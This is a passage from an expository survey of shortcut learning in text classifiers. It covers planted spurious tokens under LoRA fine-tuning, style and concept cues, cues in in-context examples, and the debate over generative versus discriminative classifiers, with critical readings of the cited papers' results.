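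Late attention can also promote shortcuts that nobody planted. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of a right and a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the right answer for 50.5% of these prompts, no better than guessing, but for 95.2% of prompts without negation. Blocking later layers from attending to earlier words raised its accuracy on the negated prompts to 67.8%, and the other five models improved too. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best layer at which to start blocking for each model and to report the results.

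### Stray tokens and low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning of a large model is expensive because it changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, the adapted model uses

W' = W + BA

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the adapter's rank. As *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains, this reduces the number of trained weights from mn to r(m + n). For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, that means 8,192 weights at rank 1 and about 524,000 at rank 64, instead of 16.8 million. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), adapters of rank 4 to 32 for a Gemma model with 9 billion weights contained only 0.05% to 0.39% as many weights as the model.

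In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how LoRA responds to poorly cleaned data. They added dates, country names or HTML tags to training texts that shared a label. Tokens like these can get into real datasets as leftover markup or metadata, for example if the positive and negative examples come from different websites.

When every training review with one label contained a date, the model learned to rely on the date almost completely. When all 25,000 test reviews contained a date, the model gave at least 98% of them that label, regardless of their content. The effect was smaller when fewer training reviews contained a date.

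Most of the other experiments added tokens to half of the training texts with one label, equal to 10% of each text's length. The table shows the results on IMDB. Each figure is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the tokens are added to the test reviews.

| Model | Weights | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
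| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | not tested |

Mateos Salles and colleagues call this gap "accuracy degradation", but a positive figure means that the tokens helped, because they marked the same label in the test set as in training. The gap is also hard to compare between models. Suppose there are c equally weighted labels, the token always produces the label it went with in training, and the model recognises a share a of that label's texts without it. If half of those texts contain the token, then

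gap = (1 − a) / 2c

With two labels, the gap can't exceed 25 points. If a model correctly classifies 96% of the label's reviews without the token, the gap is only 1 point, even if the token completely controls its predictions. Llama 3's small gaps are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't rely on the cue. By the same formula, the gap of 20.1 means the smallest model at rank 1 misclassified about 80% of the label's reviews when they had no token.

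On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, the limit is 10 points. At rank 16, four of the six models came within one point of it, so they almost never chose that option without the token. The questions were probably too hard for these small models, so the token was the easiest thing to learn.

The gap shrank as the rank increased, and the researchers suggest that a larger adapter can learn to use the token and the review's content together. But the length of training explains much of the difference. For the smallest model, the gap at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 training steps to 5.3 after 30,000, while at rank 64 it fell from 7.0 to 4.3. A very small adapter seems to learn the token first and the reviews later. This would fit *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), which found that LoRA training made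 models worse on inference examples that annotators had disagreed about, while full fine-tuning made them better. A small adapter may favour the most consistent patterns, and a planted token is more consistent than anything else in the data.

A higher rank can widen the gap. When Arctic-embed-l was trained on texts with only one added country name or HTML tag, the gap grew from about 0.7 points at rank 1 to about 3 at rank 64. For dates, it shrank slightly.

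Using a larger model doesn't reliably prevent the problem either, since a Mistral model with 24 billion weights had a gap of 12.3 points. Despite the paper's title, the problem isn't specific to LoRA, as both models with 3 billion weights had larger gaps after full fine-tuning than at any LoRA rank. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) warns that such comparisons often depend on uncontrolled settings such as the learning rate, so the table can't establish which method is safer in general.

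### Cleaning the data

Mateos Salles and colleagues tested several ways to remove or detect stray tokens. Grammar-correction programs left 70% to 95% of them in the text, because a name or number in the wrong place isn't necessarily a grammatical error.

Having a language model paraphrase the training texts worked better. When the researchers added the misleading token to test reviews, the share of wrong predictions fell from 50.1% to 18.8%. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes, since the same type of classifier mislabelled about 20% of reviews without any planted tokens. But paraphrasing can make a stray token look natural. One model turned "effective but too-tepid biopic Argentina" into a sentence about a biographical film on Argentina. When paraphrasing preserved most of the tokens, they still changed most predictions.

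The researchers also propose comparing how widely a model spreads its attention in texts with each label. They measure the spread by entropy, and suggest checking the data if one label's entropy is below 95% of the other's. The published examples all compare the same two reviews, and the one without the planted token is clearly longer. Attention can spread over more tokens in a longer text, so length may explain part of the difference in entropy.

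Counting words before training is simpler. If a token occurs n times in a balanced two-label dataset, always with the same label, its z-statistic is √n. A name in 72 reviews has a z of 8.5, well above Gardner and colleagues' threshold of about 5, while a name in 24 reviews is just below it. Dates are harder to catch this way because each one may appear only once, so the count has to treat "contains a date" as a single feature, as UNMASK's rules do.

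### Wording, style and subject

Not every cue is a word that a simple count would find. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted cues of three kinds:

- Occurrence cues were the word "honestly", a set of 15 phrases with the same meaning, or a sentence saying that the author wrote the text in a certain country or city. The countries and cities in the test set were new.
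- Style cues were formal or casual language, or imitations of Shakespeare or Hemingway. A Llama model rewrote the texts.
- Concept cues were extra comments in beer reviews, where the task was to rate how the beer felt in the mouth. In one version, comments on aroma went with high ratings and comments on appearance with low ones. In the other, the opinion of the aroma matched the rating.

Most of the cues became more common as the rating or the emotion's intensity rose. For example, "honestly" appeared in none of the one-star Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, half of the three-star ones and all of the five-star ones. A reversed test set had the opposite pattern. The table shows how many points of F1, averaged over the labels, each model lost on the reversed set compared with the ordinary one. The first five rows are for texts labelled with one of four emotions, and the last two are for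 beer reviews.

| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 15.0 | 30.8 | 45.0 |
| Phrases like "honestly" | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 44.8 |
| Country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 34.6 | 33.6 |
| Formal or casual | 49.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 18.5 | 49.0 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 | 31.6 | 23.2 | 42.6 |
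| Aroma or appearance | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| Matching opinion of aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 21.2 | 22.2 |

The Llama models mostly lost less than BERT, but they still lost more than 30 points to style cues. Rewriting can also change how positive a text sounds, especially in middling reviews, so style may not account for all of this loss. Size made no consistent difference among the Llama models. On Yelp reviews with "honestly", Llama 2 13B lost 56 points and the 7B version only 4, but the larger loss wasn't statistically significant, probably because results varied widely between runs.

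The last three columns show methods meant to make models more robust. A2R and CR select the parts of a text that justify the label and use only those. AFR retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on underrepresented kinds of example. None of them resisted every cue. A small loss is also a poor measure of robustness when a model does badly to begin with. A2R lost only 1.1 points when the cue was countries and cities, but it scored just 46 on the ordinary test set and 45 on the reversed set. BERT fell from 85 to 42, and Llama 3 8B scored 77 on the reversed set.

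Cues can also affect the later stages of training that turn a language model into an assistant. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) planted cues at levels of 10% and 90% in data for several methods. In one instruction-following task, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers averaged 40.1% accuracy at the lower level and 37.1% at the higher one. The drop was small, but it was larger for the Llama model with 70 billion weights (4.2 points) than for the one with 3 billion (1.6 points).

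### Cues in the examples of a prompt

A model can pick up a cue without any training. In in-context learning, the prompt contains a few labelled examples, and the model labels the next text by analogy. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one label, then to test texts with a different label. When the cue was a single word, GPT-2 large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0%. As on HANS, a score this far below 50% suggests that the model is using a shortcut rather than guessing.

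The table shows results for OPT models, an older family from Meta, with four examples in the prompt. Accuracy is in percent, and losses are in percentage points.

| Weights | SST-2 accuracy | Loss from word | Loss from sentence | Product review accuracy | Loss from word | Loss from sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 90.1 | 7.8 | 49.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 89.3 | 3.8 | 58.6 |
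| 6.7 billion | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 89.0 | 5.4 | 49.2 |
| 13 billion | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 92.3 | 24.4 | 34.6 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. The largest model lost the most in three of the four comparisons, but it lost the least when the cue was a sentence in product reviews. The paper also reports the trend on the task of finding a film director's name in a text, but when the cue in that task was a word, the loss fell from 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model to 6.6 for the largest.

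A cue in just one of eight examples lowered accuracy, and a cue at the end of the text lowered it more than one at the start. Adding the cue only to the examples or only to the test texts changed accuracy by a few points at most, so the inserted words did little harm by themselves. Using more examples reduced the drop in accuracy, but choosing examples that gave high accuracy on ordinary text did not.

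*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) supports the concern about model size. It tested six shortcuts and found larger models more prone to them, whether or not the prompt included examples. Models often did worse with examples than without.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examined a remedy that trains Gemma and Llama models to give the same answer with and without a cue. The models followed cues less but didn't learn to tell misleading cues from useful ones. The study also found a flaw in how such experiments score answers. Both models often answered every example in the prompt before the question, so a program that read only the first line scored the answer to an example instead. Correcting this lowered the original Gemma model's average score for following unfamiliar cues from 0.596 to 0.546.

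### Whether planted cues exaggerate the problem

Some planted cues are no stronger than natural ones. In SNLI, for example, "tall human" always goes with the label neutral and occurs in about 0.1% of the training pairs. At that frequency, some planted actors' names misled GPT-2, but others hardly did. A date planted in half of the texts with one label is far stronger than most natural cues. The word "gay" in Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments was much rarer and a much less reliable sign of its label.

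Results for a perfect cue can greatly overstate how much a model relies on a slightly weaker one. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, an attribution method gave "honestly" an average score of 1.58 towards a five-star rating when all five-star training reviews contained the word, but only 0.53 when 80% of them did.

The tests also put the misleading cue in every text, which is rare in real data. If a misleading actor's name lowers accuracy by 33 points on reviews that contain it, but appears in only one review in a thousand, overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 points. This would hardly matter to a website that averages thousands of reviews, but the errors all affect films with the same actor, and in toxicity detection they would all affect the same group of people.

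Planted cues can also make the problem look easier to solve than it is. A stray date has no meaning in a film review, so a method can remove it without losing evidence. Natural cues such as negation are partly legitimate, and bystander words like "spielberg" occur alongside real praise. It is also harder to tell whether a model uses natural cues, as with the sentiment words that UNMASK tested. Ravuru and Srivastava report that training the model to depend less on those words didn't help.

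## Generative and discriminative classifiers: does the training objective matter

BERT and most other text classifiers learn only to predict a label from a text. Some researchers suspect that this objective encourages shortcuts, because a single cue can be enough to predict the label, and training then does little to make the model learn anything else. They propose training classifiers to predict the text from the label instead, so that the model has to account for every word. Two recent papers tested this idea on text and reached opposite conclusions.

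### Two ways to choose a label

A discriminative classifier learns the probability of each label y given the text x:

prediction = the label y with the highest p(y | x)

A generative classifier learns how probable the text is given each label. Multiplying this by p(y), the share of texts that have the label, gives the joint probability of text and label:

prediction = the label y with the highest p(x | y) × p(y)

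Naive Bayes, one of the classifiers that Pang and colleagues trained on film reviews, is a simple generative classifier that treats words as independent. A modern version uses a language model that reads from left to right. Each training text starts with a special token for its label, and the model learns to predict every word from the label and the words before it:

p(x | y) = product over words i of p(x_i | earlier words, y)

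To classify a new text, this label-first model processes it once with each possible label in front and picks the label that makes the text most probable. If the label token comes after the text, the same network can predict the label in a single pass. This label-last model uses the discriminative rule, even if it was also trained to predict the words.

With perfect knowledge of the data, both rules would give the same answer. They differ in what a model learns from limited training.

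### One strong cue and three weak ones

Suppose "Hanks" is 99 times as common in positive training reviews as in negative ones, and "warm", "clever" and "brisk" are each three times as common. The two labels are equally frequent, each of the four words makes up one in a thousand words overall, and the words occur independently. The table shows the loss on a positive review consisting of these four words. The discriminative loss is −ln p(y | x), and the generative loss is −ln p(x | y).

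| What the model has learned | Discriminative loss | Generative loss |
|---|---|---|
| No link between words and labels | 0.693 | 27.63 |
| The link for "Hanks" only | 0.010 | 26.95 |
| The links for all four words | 0.0004 | 25.73 |

Learning about "Hanks" lowers both losses by 0.68. After that, the discriminative loss is almost zero, and the other three words can lower it by only 0.01. Those three words lower the generative loss by 1.22, more than "Hanks" did, because a generative model has to predict each word separately.

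However, a generative classifier that has learned all the words still uses the cue. If a negative review contains "Hanks" and three words that are each three times as common in negative reviews, the odds are 99/27, or 3.7 to 1, in favour of positive, and the classifier gets the review wrong. Five such words are needed to outweigh the name (99/243). A discriminative model that has learned only "Hanks" would be wrong no matter how many of these words the review contained.

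The argument also depends on how often the cue appears. If only a few reviews mention Hanks, a discriminative model has to learn to use "clever" from all the others.

### Early evidence from question answering

Lewis and Fan (2019) made this argument for reading comprehension in *Generative Question Answering*. One SQuAD question asks which Bond producer would not confirm that the film had changed to accommodate the Mexican authorities, and the passage names only one producer. A discriminative model can pick that name without using the rest of the question. Their generative model has to predict the question from the answer, so it must also connect "would not confirm" to the passage's "denied".

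Two discriminative models and one generative model were trained on sets of about 1,000 questions whose passages contained only one candidate answer of the right type, such as a single date. They were then tested on passages with several such candidates. The discriminative models got F1 scores between 37 and 48, not much better than always choosing the first candidate. The generative model scored between 62 and 73.

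This is a large advantage, but the training objective may not account for all of it. The generative model also had a different design and used representations from a pretrained language model, which BiDAF, one of the two models it was compared with, lacked. Its lead was much smaller on Jia and Liang's distractors, where it scored 47.3 and the best earlier model scored 46.6.

Its training was also not purely generative. Lewis and Fan found that a model can become good at predicting questions while ignoring the answer, so they added a second stage that trained the model to prefer the right answer over wrong ones. This raised F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions from 80.1 to 83.7. The worked example suggests why the second stage helps. Even after the model learns all four links, a generative loss of 25.73 remains, and most of the ways a language model can reduce it, such as learning grammar, have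 nothing to do with the label.

### The case that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five benchmarks with known spurious features. They trained every classifier from scratch and used no information about the spurious features to train or select them. On all five benchmarks, the generative classifiers had the highest accuracy either on unfamiliar data or on the worst group, meaning the group classified least accurately. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos, worst-group accuracy was 79.4% for the generative classifier and 32.2% for a discriminative classifier with ordinary training.

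CivilComments is the only one of the benchmarks that contains text, and the result there is less impressive. The generative classifier was a label-first language model with 42 million weights, and the main discriminative one was a BERT-type network with 67 million. The generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy (61.4% against 53.3%) but lower average accuracy (79.8% against 90.6%), which would mean about 14,000 more errors on the test set. Calling every comment non-toxic would give an average accuracy of about 89%. A discriminative classifier trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments reached 58.1% on its worst group and kept an average of 90.1%.

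A second comparison on the same comments isolates the effect of the objective better, because it used the same network and changed only the position of the label. The label-first version scored 61.4% on its worst group and the label-last version 35.7%. Training the label-last version to predict the words as well left its score almost unchanged (35.4%). Li and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the label-first version does better simply because predicting text teaches a model better features.

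They attribute the advantage to a training signal that persists. To test this, they measured gradients, which show how strongly each comment changes the weights. The discriminative model's gradients soon shrank towards zero for comments that fitted the spurious correlation, while the generative model's stayed high for all comments. This fits the worked example, but Li and colleagues point out that a generative model can always make a text slightly more probable, so its gradients never reach zero. The large gradients may come from learning about grammar rather than toxicity.

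They also studied artificial data with one genuine feature, one spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and over a thousand noise features. The generative method was linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each label's data. It gave almost no weight to the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression, the discriminative method, needed thousands. But when the genuine feature varied four times as much within each label, the generative method did worse on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers rely most on whichever features agree most consistently with the label. This protects them from a spurious feature only if the genuine feature is more consistent.

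### The case against

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon retested the claim in *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026). They argue that linear discriminant analysis has an unfair advantage on artificial data because its assumptions match how the data was made. On similar data, they compared two small neural networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 weights), both trained by gradual adjustment. The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy with small, medium and large training sets. The result was the same for a pair of transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2.

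The generative network's accuracy also fell almost to chance as the researchers added noise features. This looks more like a failure to model the data than reliance on a shortcut, since a classifier that followed the spurious feature would still be 90% accurate on data like the training set.

In a test on text, a language model rewrote SST-2 film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. The share of positive reviews in slang, and of negative reviews in Shakespearean English, ranged from 50% to 90%. At 90%, a label-first GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy near zero, compared with about 27% for BERT. Both had an overall accuracy of about 90%. This must have been measured on reviews with the same link between style and sentiment as the training data, because overall accuracy on four equal groups couldn't exceed about 75% if one group was near zero. A classifier that used only style would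 also get about 90% on such reviews.

GPT-2 had the lower worst-group accuracy even at 50/50, where style doesn't predict the label, so part of the gap must have another cause. But the gap widened steadily as the link between style and label grew stronger, which is better evidence of a shortcut.

Kasa and colleagues reverse the usual argument to explain the result. A generative model has to learn everything that typically goes with a label, including the spurious features, so it assigns a low probability to a positive review in Shakespearean English even when given the positive label. A discriminative model can ignore features it doesn't need for predicting the label, but this helps only if the genuine evidence is easy enough to learn. BERT's 27% shows that it also relied heavily on style.

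Style may be an especially hard cue for a generative classifier to handle because it affects most of the words in a review. After the first "'tis", an ideal model would assign a higher probability to a later "doth" whatever the label, so the style would count as evidence only once. A weaker model may treat each archaic word as new evidence, as Naive Bayes does, until the style outweighs the sentiment. Neither paper tests whether this happens.

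### Where the two papers disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what was tested. Four of Li and colleagues' five benchmarks consist of images, and the Amazon paper has no image results. The artificial experiments used different generative methods, and only the Amazon paper tested a cue spread over the whole text. Li and colleagues also accept that neither approach is always better, so their title claims more than their analysis does. *Chroma-VAE* had already reported that generative models alone don't prevent shortcut learning.

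On CivilComments, however, the results contradict each other. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. The first two columns of Kasa and colleagues' results are for models trained from scratch, as Li and colleagues' models were.

| Model | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues, 30 million weights | Kasa and colleagues, 120 million weights | Kasa and colleagues, pretrained |
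|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-type | 90.6 / 53.3 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| Label-first | 79.8 / 61.4 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| Label-last | 91.7 / 35.4 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |

The label-first model has the highest worst-group accuracy in one paper and the lowest in the other. The label-last models, which also learned to predict the words, are just as inconsistent. Their average accuracy is almost the same in both papers, but their worst-group accuracy differs by about 18 points, more than twice the 8-point advantage that Li and colleagues found for the generative classifier over the BERT-type one. Training details therefore seem to matter at least as much as the objective. The Amazon team also ran each text experiment with only one random seed.

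One such detail is how the researchers chose the final version of each model. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, which gives the toxic and non-toxic classes equal weight. The Amazon team used a weighted F1 score, in which non-toxic comments dominate because they are far more numerous. The first criterion favours models that flag many comments, and the second favours models that flag few and miss more abuse. This could explain much of the difference between the label-first models, but probably not that between the label-last models, whose average accuracy hardly changed.

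In the Amazon paper, a label-first model with 3.3 million weights scored 0% on its worst group, which the paper describes as complete failure on the hardest demographic subgroup. This score is not evidence of a shortcut, because the model had failed to learn the task. Its accuracy of 88.6% and F1 of 0.833 are exactly what a classifier would get by calling every comment non-toxic. A small BERT-type model trained to fill in a masked label got the same scores and had also failed to learn the task.

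Large language models are trained to predict words, but a model prompted to classify a text processes the text first and then predicts the label. As Li and colleagues note, this is discriminative classification, so results for models that start from the label and predict the text don't apply to it.

### What generative classification costs

A label-first model needs one run per label, so choosing among six emotions takes six runs where BERT takes one. Tasks with many possible answers take many more runs. Lewis and Fan's model scored 250 candidate answers for each question, and F1 fell from 83.7 to 61.4 when they limited it to ten candidates.

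Members of the Amazon team had measured other drawbacks a year earlier in *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). They trained models from scratch on nine datasets, using between 128 examples and the full training set. Training a 12-layer label-first model on a full dataset took 5 to 10 hours on eight processors, compared with 2 to 5 hours for a BERT-type model. The label-first model was more accurate with few examples, but its lead shrank as the data grew, and it was less accurate when both were trained on all the data. One-layer generative models barely improved with more data.

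An older study, *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2020), found the same pattern. It trained a model to predict the hypothesis from the premise and the label. With 100 SNLI examples per label, the model scored 50.6%, slightly ahead of RoBERTa's 49.3%. With the full training set, it scored 82.2%, compared with 91.7% for RoBERTa and 87.6% for ESIM, a discriminative model without RoBERTa's pretraining.

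The evidence on calibration is mixed. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. On film reviews with five sentiment levels, the BERT-type model was well calibrated with any amount of data. With few examples, label-first models were better calibrated than label-last ones on seven of the nine datasets. The label-first model was more sensitive to damaged text than the BERT-type model. Its F1 dropped by 10% when 38% of the tokens were missing, while the BERT-type model's F1 dropped by that much when 51% were missing.

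Generative classifiers also reveal more about their training data. In a membership inference attack, an outsider uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular text was in the training set. Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on nine datasets in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)* and found fully generative ones the most vulnerable. These models learn how probable each text is, so an unusually high score can reveal that a text was memorised. The leak was largest when the attacker could see the raw scores for each label, so Makroo and colleagues advise releasing only the final probabilities.
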